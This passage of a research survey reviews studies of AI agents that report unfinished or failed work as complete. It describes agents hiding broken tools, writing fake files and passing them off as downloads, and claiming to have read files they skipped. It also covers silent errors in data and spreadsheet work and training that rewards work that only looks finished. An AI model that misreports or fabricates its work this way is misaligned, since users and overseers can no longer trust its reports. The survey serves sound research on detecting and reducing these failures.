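Many agents can start subagents, which are copies of the agent or smaller models that each do part of the job. This should help with a review of 519 files. Smyth and colleagues tested whether it does in another 1,200 runs with the three Claude and three GPT models. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
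|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage without making agents more honest. That is right about the incomplete reviews, but the last row matters more to a user, who would have received a misleading review about a third less often with subagents. The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is hard to interpret because the two columns cover different incomplete reviews, and delegation may have completed many of those that would have admitted a gap. Either way, admissions fell from 66 to 12, and users were almost never told about the gaps that remained in delegated reviews.

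One possible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents tell it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and known faults at release.

### Tasks that no agent could finish

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents report when they cannot do the work as asked, whereas the work in OverclaimBench was possible. The researchers wrote 200 short tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and disabled a tool or withheld information that each task required. Any confident report of success therefore had to be false or rest on something other than the requested source. They tested 11 models, all since replaced by newer ones, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

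When the tool for reading a file was broken, the models gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, they answered without mentioning the problem in 76.4% of cases on average. In another set of tasks, the requested file would not open but a similarly named one in the same folder would, and the models used the wrong file without saying so in 53.6% of cases. One agent recorded in its log that it had found no dose for the drug Xarelto, then supplied a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

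The most elaborate failures occurred when models were asked to fetch a document that did not exist online and then analyse it. Ten of the 11 models concealed that the download had failed in 42.5% to 82.5% of cases. In 25% to 70% of cases, they wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download, so a person who checked the folder would have found a file there. The exception was GPT-5, which consistently labelled its substitutes as synthetic.

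Many of the original tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues then removed that requirement for three of the worst models, and undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one, from 87.5% to 52.5% for another and from 95% to 72.5% for the third. Part of the original rate therefore came from the instructions, since an agent told to reply with a single option can't easily report that a file wouldn't open. Businesses that feed an agent's answer straight into another program impose the same restriction, but they could add a field for reporting problems.

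Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but undisclosed failures still occurred in 25% to 50% of cases. *DecepEval* (2026) found that agents misreported more often in all three kinds of task when instructions urged them to report success than when instructions were neutral. In one case, the instructions warned that an honest report of unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. A manager who writes "this must be finished today" may get a more confident report instead of more finished work, although the experiment used much blunter pressure.

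### Searches that stop too early

Research tasks often have no natural end, so an agent has to decide for itself when it knows enough. Unlike a broken tool, stopping too early leaves no error message. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

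For *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions, such as finding a singer who was born in one place, won a certain prize and recorded with a certain label. A language model tracked the agent's steps on each question. For every candidate answer and every condition, it recorded whether the search results supported the condition and whether the agent seemed to believe that the condition held. The researchers called an answer underverified if the results contradicted or failed to support at least one condition. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts 93% of the time.

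Among the trained agents, Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest rate of underverified answers, at 52.1% of the questions, and the worst agent had a rate of 94.9%. Of all Tongyi DeepResearch's answers, 19.1% were correct but underverified, and a test that scored only the final answer would have counted these as successes. Answers were counted as underverified whether or not the agent mentioned its doubts, so the measure is a count of unsupported answers rather than overclaims.

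Ko and colleagues found four ways of going wrong, and an agent could combine several in one search:

- asserting a condition without evidence;
- overlooking evidence against it;
- repeating searches that turned up nothing new;
- stopping before looking at a condition at all.

Tongyi DeepResearch stopped early in 33% of its searches, compared with 55% for a simpler agent that had instructions but no special training. But it claimed without evidence that conditions were met in 20% of searches, compared with 7% for the simpler agent. Its longer searches covered more of the conditions but did not always establish that they were met.

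Newer models have the same difficulty with larger collections. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three agents, 100 times each, on finding every relevant document in collections of thousands or hundreds of thousands, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction. GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the relevant documents on average and GPT-6-Astra found 69.6%. Both mostly wrote keyword rules and applied them to documents they never read. In 184 of their 200 runs, the final message did not acknowledge that the search was not exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5 handed most of the reading to subagents and found 81.9%. In 72 of its 100 runs, it said that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned some lesser limitation.

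Current agents can therefore report gaps in their work, but the experiment cannot show whether this result is due to the model or to Claude Code, because the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5.5 also cost nearly nine times as much as GPT-6.1-Sol. A much weaker model that the researchers forced to read every document found 80.8% and cost less than either. If completeness matters, forcing an agent to go through every item may be cheaper than buying a better agent and relying on it to do so.

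*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, measures how often an agent's claim of completion is false. Two reviewers labelled each run's closing summary without knowing how the run had gone. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233, or 32%, came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. These are false successes, the kind of error Advani counted in customer service. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished, and few ended because it ran out of time.

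### What developers measure themselves

Developers have begun to test for false completion reports before release. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in GPT-5.6's coding traffic in that model's card. In a review of the Fable 5 card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

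That is a large improvement, but in OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks. A model that has learned to admit that its code doesn't work may still say that it read 100 files when it read 78. A low rate on a developer's test is good evidence about similar tasks, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped giving misleading reports on other tasks.

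Progress from one version to the next isn't steady either. In a later card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed operator instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is a different failure from claiming, unprompted, that unfinished work is done, and a change in either might not show up in a single "honesty" score.

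In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that he had found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less reliable in his own work than their system cards had led him to expect. He suspects that his unusual use partly explains this, since he gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them to run for a long time. But he also argues that agents misreport most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that this limit moves with every release. If so, a developer who repeats the same tests on each new model will see the rate of misreporting fall even if the new model behaves just as badly on the harder work people now give it.

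### Does training reward work that only looks finished?

Greenblatt calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. It often gives one score for the whole attempt, sometimes after seeing only the final result.

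A grader might, for example, give 10 points for a report of complete work, 6 for one that admits a gap, and 0 for a false claim that it catches. An agent that skipped some files would get 6 by saying so. If it claimed to have read everything, and the grader caught one in five such claims, it would average 8. Lying scores better on average than admitting the gap as long as the grader catches fewer than 40% of false claims. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so the agent can learn to make false claims without intending to deceive. Long and tedious tasks make the problem worse, because doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it takes no more than before.

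Some direct evidence supports this account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, one of its 2025 models, to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI could see its own training, so its explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, though it concerns one older model. As a remedy, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure.

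The remedy seems to have worked only in narrow cases. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document didn't exist, but it failed to mention a missing download tool in 72.5% of cases and a broken file reader in 62.5%. A year later, on OverclaimBench, where the tasks were possible but long, 93.6% of the GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

Greenblatt's evidence is more anecdotal but closer to everyday work. He asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and presented this as a choice made for compatibility. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. He noticed that agents tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and that an agent asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions would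 usually say at once that it had not. Both observations fit a model that training has rewarded for hiding weak spots. He says he often can't tell whether the cause is a bad motive or a lack of skill, and he isn't sure how much of the problem better grading would remove. For work like his own, he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

### Explanations that do not need a bad grader

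Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were short enough for the model to finish nearly every time, its reports of completion were true and the graders were right to reward them. But the model could have learned either "report what you did" or "end with a report of completion", because both rules would have produced the same reports in training. They produce different reports only when the model leaves work unfinished, such as when it is given 519 files and stops after 106. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

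Guo and colleagues suggest more simply that an agent may treat a tool failure as a glitch and carry on, because the failure usually appears as a short line of text in the middle of a long record, with nothing to mark it as a reason to stop. An agent deep into a long review may also have lost track of which files it has opened. Ko and colleagues tested a remedy by showing agents an up-to-date ledger of which conditions the evidence supported. For one agent without special training, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to search for longer cut underverified answers nearly as much, to 52.9%, but barely improved accuracy. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the ledger made almost no difference (52.1% to 51.4%), although a smaller model was keeping it. Losing track of work therefore seems to be a real part of the problem for some agents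 but a minor part for others.

Much of the available evidence fits more than one explanation. Smyth and colleagues point out that the evaluation group METR saw the most cheating on its hardest tasks. A bad grader would be easiest to fool on those tasks, but a model used to finishing everything would also first fail to finish there. The pressure experiments in *DecepEval* show that agents respond to incentives in their instructions, but not how agents came to overclaim without such incentives. The comparison between Tongyi DeepResearch and the simpler agent is also hard to interpret because the two use different language models.

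Training records would be the most direct evidence of whether bad grading causes false completion reports. A developer could sample attempts that claimed completion and earned high scores, then check the claims against the trajectories. If many claims were false, the graders were rewarding false reports. If almost none were false but the finished model still overclaims on long tasks, bad grading cannot be the main cause.

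Developers could also test the causes experimentally, using copies of a model that does not yet overclaim. They would train one copy only on short tasks that it always finishes, so that no false claim ever earns a reward, and then give it a long file review. If it falsely claims to have read everything, goal misgeneralisation is enough to produce the behaviour. They would train two more copies on long tasks that are often left unfinished, with one graded only on its report and the other on its full trajectory. If bad grading matters, false claims should become more common in the copy graded on its report and rarer in the other. The results might well point to both causes, since a habit learned on short tasks would survive on long ones if the grader couldn't tell finished work from unfinished work.

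Testing whether an agent has simply lost track of its work requires no model training. Just before the agent writes its report, a program could give it a list of the files it has not opened. An agent that had only lost track should then admit that it has not read them, or go back and read them. If it still claims a complete review, forgetting does not explain the false claim.

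## Tests of data analyses and spreadsheets with known answers

An agent can do everything it says it did and still deliver a wrong number. To measure how often this happens, researchers give agents problems with known answers and check their results. Researchers often don't record whether the agent warned the recipient that a result might be wrong, so many of these tests count all faulty work, not just silent errors.

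Suppose a manager asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, use a question like this to show how many choices a single answer depends on. To put numbers on it, say that North took $900,000 from 300 paying customers, or $3,000 each, and South took $600,000 from 150, or $4,000 each. The answer is South, but any one of these mistakes would make it North:

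| Fault | What the agent does | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Reads an old export in which South's revenue is $420,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| Wrong filter | Counts South's 100 trial accounts as customers | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Wrong join | Matches invoices to customers by name, and loses $210,000 of South's revenue to spelling differences | $3,000 | $2,600 |
| Wrong denominator | Divides by the number of invoices (600 in North, 500 in South) | $1,500 | $1,200 |
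| Wrong definition | Compares total revenue | $900,000 | $600,000 |

All five analyses run to the end and return the name of one region. A misspelled file name would have stopped the program, but none of these mistakes breaks a rule of the programming language.

A join, which combines two tables, can also produce too many rows. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side, with first place next to first place, second next to second, and so on. The agent didn't specify how to match the rows, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. The resulting table had 25 rows instead of five, and only five of them were right. In another case, a join that keeps only rows with a match in both tables dropped an entire year of data.

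### How often failed analyses look normal

Both cases come from tests of data-analysis agents. The tests included an audit of DS-STAR, an agent that checks its own analysis over several rounds. Yan and colleagues ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench (104 questions about large collections of mixed files), DA-Code (500 data-cleaning, machine-learning and exploratory tasks) and DABStep (450 questions about financial data). It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those runs it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

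Those 405 results account for 69.8% of the zero-scored runs and 38% of all tasks. DS-STAR delivered nothing usable on 84 tasks, so the 405 are 41.8% of the 970 results it did deliver. That 41.8% is the residual error rate for someone who accepts every result without checking it.

The researchers counted silent errors with only one underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might well make fewer. They also tested two other models on KramaBench but reported only scores for them. DS-STAR scored 0.484 out of 1 on that benchmark with DeepSeek and 0.530 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so it gave wrong or incomplete answers with both models.

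The count also depends on the benchmarks' answer keys. If a key is wrong, or a question has two reasonable readings, a sound analysis can score zero and be counted as a silent error. The audit could also miss silent errors, because it covered only runs that scored zero. A result that earned partial credit or matched the key by luck could still contain an undisclosed mistake.

### Stopping a bad step before it runs

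Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to turn some of these silent errors into visible ones. It leaves the interpretation of the question to the language model, but a separate program compares the model's choices with the data:

1. Before any question arrives, RADAR examines the files and records their sheets, columns and typical values. It also notes whether it has seen all of a file or only part.
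2. The language model breaks the question into the pieces of information it needs. RADAR finds the relevant files and passages, and keeps their exact locations.
3. The agent submits each step in a fixed form that names the input tables, the operation and the result. For example, it might join two tables by year and name the result T3.
4. Before running a query, RADAR looks for conflicts with what it knows about the tables. It rejects a column name that doesn't exist. It also rejects a merger of two multi-row tables with no pairing condition, unless the agent explicitly wants every combination.
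5. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR shows the agent the values actually present. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct.
6. Before accepting the final answer, RADAR checks that it has the required type and that any required files exist.

RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. If that list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the values that exist. If it has only a preview of the column, it accepts the filter, because "United States" might appear further down.

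With the same model and tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, or from 41.8% to 28.1% of delivered results. Tasks with no usable result fell from 84 to 24. Faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell the most, from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has no key, but it can't determine from the tables that "last quarter" meant the fiscal quarter.

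The checks account for only part of the difference between the two systems. When the researchers switched off RADAR's checks, feedback and repairs, silent errors rose to 377. When they kept the checks but gave the agent only basic information about the files at the start, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made, so the checks helped little when the agent started from poor information. The full system still delivered a silent error in more than a quarter of its results.

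### Right answers from wrong queries

In the example of the manager's question about regions, if the faulty join had lost $90,000 of South's revenue instead of $210,000, South would still have ranked first, with $3,400 per customer to $3,000. The analysis would have matched the answer key, although the same query might return the wrong region next quarter.

Dutta and Moharir tested how often a model gets right answers from faulty queries. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 database questions and compared its queries with reference queries. When the model wrote its query directly, it got 20 answers right, but 11 of those came from queries that failed the comparison, for instance because they used the wrong filter or grouping. When it first summarised its plan in ordinary language, 13 of its 22 right answers came from queries that failed. When it first filled in a structured plan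 listing the tables, join key, filters and calculation, 11 of 24 did.

The share therefore fell from 55.0% to 45.8% with the structured plan, but the number of badly founded answers stayed at 11. With so few correct answers, the experiment can't show that the plan helped. The comparison may also have been too strict, since two differently written queries can both be right. A structured plan could still help a reviewer, who can check a few stated choices more easily than a page of code.

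In the same experiment, 84 of the 100 queries the model wrote directly ran without an error, but only 20 returned the expected answer.

### When the wrong number comes from a tool

Sometimes an agent reasons soundly, but a tool gives it incomplete or wrong data. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. A request passes through a wrapper, a small program that translates it, and then an API, the interface through which the database answers other programs. Either layer can lose information without reporting an error.

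For example, the AMPSphere website shows how likely a protein fragment is to kill microbes or damage red blood cells, but its API leaves both figures out. ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, records which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. Its API returns this information, but the wrapper drops it. In both cases, the agent receives a valid reply with nothing to show that a field is missing.

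Singh and colleagues confirmed failures in 91 of 198 test cases (46%) covering 15 databases. They traced 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and only a few to an agent misreading a complete reply. The 46% is the share of suspected faults that turned out to be real, not an estimate of how often tools fail, because the researchers had a language model search the documentation for likely faults and then wrote tests for those faults. They also noticed that the agent usually reported an obvious problem, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a list of results might be cut short.

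Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, planted errors in tool output to test whether agents notice them. A program let each tool run normally and then changed the result before the agent saw it. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent received a result that gave the same amount for Store A. The agent could have found the mistake by looking at the rows of the original table, which stayed unchanged, but not by checking whether $450,000 was plausible.

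When errors were planted, a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67% across three agent frameworks. The drop would probably have been larger if every run had received a planted error, but 14–26% of them did not. In a smaller comparison using numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini repeated the wrong result without any check in 38–79% of the runs that received one, depending on which of four frameworks it ran in. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in three of those frameworks, did so in 17–26% of such runs.

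Running the task again worked better than asking the agent to verify its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks with a single attempt, 90% when a second attempt had to verify the first answer, and 100% when the second attempt started from scratch. These figures overstate the benefit of retrying, because the program corrupted only the first suitable result and any later call could return the true one. A real tool with a faulty formula would give the same wrong answer again.

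Tao and Yin therefore also varied what the second attempt could see, using 24 tasks on public data. With clean data, fresh attempts succeeded 48 times out of 48, and reviews of the first attempt succeeded 47 times. When the tool kept returning the wrong values, both failed all 48 times. A check is useful only if it uses evidence that doesn't share the original fault, such as the raw rows or a second system.

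The main tests used very small tables, most with fewer than a dozen rows, where the source is easy to inspect. Agents may do worse on tables with millions of rows. The researchers planted the errors, so the results show how agents respond to wrong output but not how often real tools produce it.

### Workbooks built from scratch

The recipient of a spreadsheet can see its formulas, but there may be thousands of them. The first version of *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, May 2026) took its tasks from financial-modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent had to calculate the return on buying a fictional company, which meant building linked ten-year forecasts of its profit, balance sheet and cash.

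An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each workbook with an expert's solution and graded its accuracy, formulas and format. It agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgements. The highest score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on the second-hardest level. The scores include credit for formatting, such as fonts and borders, as well as for correct totals, so they are not the share of workbooks that were right.

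Two of the faults that Yen and colleagues describe would have passed a check of the final numbers. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version calculated the results elsewhere and typed them into the output columns. The numbers were correct but would not change with the inputs, like the typed-in budget total described earlier. The versions of Claude and ChatGPT that run inside Excel tended to do this too. In another workbook, a formula for the past year's earnings added up the wrong quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the answer was still right.

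*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, which has 101 new tasks written by finance experts. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Each task comes with questions that the finished workbook must answer. A program compares the answers with the key and marks the whole workbook inaccurate if even one number is wrong, missing or typed in instead of calculated. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades most of the 128 other criteria, such as clear labels, working error checks and a timeline that the user can change.

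The researchers tested 20 agents built on eight models. The best, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break only a few of the other criteria, so some of the 84% that failed contained no wrong numbers. On accuracy alone, the top agent got 59% of the tasks above the easy level right, and 45% of the hardest group.

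Those figures are strict because a task counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. One task has 130 questions. If errors were independent, an agent that got each answer right 99.5% of the time would have only about a 52% chance of getting all 130 right. A user who needs just one of those numbers faces a much smaller risk of error than someone who relies on the whole workbook.

Poeltl and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts on 12 workbooks. The judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that the workbooks met, but missed 11.1% of the violations, so they treat the pass rates as upper limits. They did not measure how professionals would score on the same tasks, so the results can't show whether a person's workbook would be better. People also make spreadsheet errors and overlook them when they check the work.

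### What the wrong workbooks got wrong

The researchers sorted the inaccurate workbooks by their main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit figure that included other income with a budget that left it out |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer blank, or wrote formulas that showed an error code |
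| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Blank answers and error codes are easy to notice, but most of the other faults look normal. Poeltl and colleagues did not report whether the agents had disclosed any of these faults, so the rate of silent errors can't be calculated from the table. The 12 Claude and GPT agents produced fewer inaccurate workbooks than the other eight. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of their failures, compared with 52% for the others. They largely avoided delivering broken files, but they misread instructions about as often as the other eight did. This suggests that silent errors from misreading and poor judgement will remain as agents improve.

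On the task with 130 questions, for instance, seven agents reported the balance of the shareholders' capital (933.6 million) when the question asked for the cash movement (26.4 million). Both numbers belong in the workbook, so a reviewer would not find the mistake by tracing the formula behind the wrong one and would have to go back to the question.

Agents can still do much of this work. The best agents solve most of the easy tasks, which don't require deep financial knowledge. On harder tasks, they generally produce complete, well-organised workbooks, and they finish far sooner than a person would. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly in a model that would take a person an estimated nine hours. The workbook still failed the test because its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed, and it broke when important inputs changed substantially. Someone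 who needed only those 130 answers could use it, but it would be unsafe to use for planning.

### Error checks that show "OK"

Professional workbooks usually contain their own checks, such as whether the balance sheet balances. A master check summarises them in one cell. In dozens of MBABench-2.0 workbooks, the master check could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken. Grok 4.6 wrote this one:

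`IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The master check counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But a check with a broken formula shows an error such as #VALUE!, which the master check doesn't count. If every check in the list broke, the master check would still show "OK". It would be safer to count the checks that show "OK" and require that count to equal the total number of checks.

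Other checks work as written but can't catch a mistake. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often test their calculations only against other figures in the same workbook. If the agent has misread the instructions, all those figures can be consistent and still be wrong.

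### Errors that carry forward

The task with 130 questions also shows how one early error can spread. The agent must forecast a company's finances for each of 3,653 days, and each day's cash balance starts from the previous day's. If the agent fails to deduct a $100 expense from cash on the first day, every later balance is $100 too high, even though each is calculated correctly from the one before. A balance-sheet check would reveal the mistake if the agent had included the expense in the profit figures, but not if it had left the expense out altogether.

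*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the same pattern in other long tasks. An agent leaves out a filter or picks a wrong identifier early on, and later steps reuse the result as if it were correct. When something looks wrong, the agent tends to patch the latest step instead of checking its earlier assumptions. In *RiskReason* (2026), a test of financial risk calculations, models sometimes calculated the starting exposures correctly but failed to carry the updated balances into later decisions. But some other failures in that test were incomplete or inconsistent reports of reasoning that may have been sound.

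Feedback from a ledger can help models correct some errors, but it may lead them to miss others. In *FinBalance* (2026), models use a company's documents to produce journal entries and a balance sheet. When the researchers told the models how their balance sheets differed from the ledger's, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents, possibly because they concentrated on making the totals agree.

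### Books that reconcile and are still wrong

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent bookkeeping tests. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its tasks, such as reconciling an account or posting invoices, which are set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. An LLM judge marked each answer against a list of about 14 points on average, and its marks matched those of experts on 97.1% of a sample.

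Claude Fable 5 did best, with 56.4% of the points. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, the highest share for any model. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right all eight times. These rates are lower than a firm would see on its ordinary work, because the researchers chose sets of tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly.

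Two balances can agree in a reconciliation even though both omit the same costs. In one example, a fictional law firm pays some costs on behalf of its clients and should record them as money it expects to get back. Muse Spark 1.1 was asked to compare the ledger for these costs with the matching account, and to look for costs recorded in the wrong place. It found that both balances were zero and reported that they agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses, so neither balance included them. The agent had found the relevant bills but had not opened the document with the instructions for recording them. It concluded that the main accounts needed no adjustment, apart from a possible later review of two unrelated cases.

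The agent had used its tools successfully, which was typical of these failures. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts and found that none failed because of a tool. Most failed because the agent applied the wrong accounting treatment or lost track of a correct intermediate result. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

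The graders in such tests can miss errors too. *Interlock* (2026) includes a payroll task in which a model had to read 26 files and prepare six consistent ones for different departments. In a weak attempt, the model calculated one employee's pending pay from 2 hours instead of 26, and the judge gave it 20 points out of 29. A stronger attempt corrected this and got all 29. When the researchers inspected the files themselves, they found that both attempts had used a tax rate of 19.5% where the rules required 22%.

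### A full year of books

A month-end test can't show how errors build up over a year, and few tests cover that long a period. AccountingBench, which the research company Penrose built in 2025, uses a year of a real business's finances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that popular models failed it, but those models are now more than a year old.

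Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a full year of records for fictional Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. The agent had to find the errors, so this tested checking books rather than keeping them. The researchers priced each missed error using the fines in Brazilian law, sometimes multiplied by the chance of a tax audit. They priced each false alarm at R$250 of an accountant's time.

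In the first round, the agents could run a program of fixed accounting rules as one of their tools, but in 38% to 42% of runs they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting any findings. Running the rules alone cost less on average than running either of the two main agents. The agents could also read a file that revealed the types of planted errors, which, if anything, should have helped them.

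In a later round, the researchers ran the rules automatically before the agent started, and also tested a stronger set of rules alone. With clean scanned documents, the stronger rules cost an average of R$108 per company and the best agent R$5,699. With poor scans, the rules' average cost rose to R$4,937, against R$5,986 for the best agent, because the rules could no longer read some documents reliably. The companies were artificial, and Theodoro and Theodoro don't treat any of their results as confirmed. But the results suggest that a firm should always run its fixed checks itself instead of letting an agent decide whether to use them.

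Fixed rules also miss some errors. When the researchers changed the date format on delivery stamps, the rules found none of 15 planted errors, while the agent found all 15. The researchers also tried using a language model only to transcribe the scanned pages, then applying the rules to the text. In a comparison across 60 companies, this cost less than combining the rules with an agent for 54 companies and more for none.

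## Tests of document edits and migrations

An agent editing a document can damage parts that nobody asked it to change. The recipient will probably check only the requested change, so the damage can easily go unnoticed. Measuring this damage is also expensive, because researchers would normally need an expert's correct version of every edited document.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem with a round-trip test. They ask a model to change a document and then reverse the change, and they compare the result with the original. If the model makes no mistakes, the two should match. Microsoft Research released their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026.

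### A ledger split and merged again

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into files by expense category. A new session with no memory of the split then merges those files in date order.

Suppose the ledger has 150 entries, one of them a $36 train ticket. If the model leaves the ticket out of the travel file, the merge can't restore it, and the final ledger has 149 entries. If the model copies the amount as $63, the final ledger has the wrong amount. But if the model puts the correct entry in the food file, the merge returns it to its proper place and the ledger gets a perfect score, even though the travel file had the wrong total. Laban and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence that the content survived, not that each edit was right. A low score could come from errors in either the split or the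 merge.

Each type of document has its own scoring program, which splits a document into parts and compares them with the original's. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect because the amount is the same. The researchers also tried GPT 5.4 as an LLM judge, but its scores agreed only moderately with the programs'. LLM judges tended to overrate documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors, so asking a second model whether two versions match is a weak way to check a document before accepting it.

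A model could cheat by returning the document unchanged. To see how often this happened, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The models attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps. In 16.7% of the steps, they attempted only part. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, which would make the scores slightly too high.

### Scores after twenty edits

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including crystallography, subtitles and recipes. Each document is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with nobody checking the document in between. These are the average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models:

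| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The researchers describe the 25-point loss as 25% of document content corrupted. Because the score weights some parts of a document more heavily than others, this doesn't mean that a quarter of the entries in a ledger were wrong.

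Python code was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 on it, the level that Laban and colleagues call ready for delegation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes.

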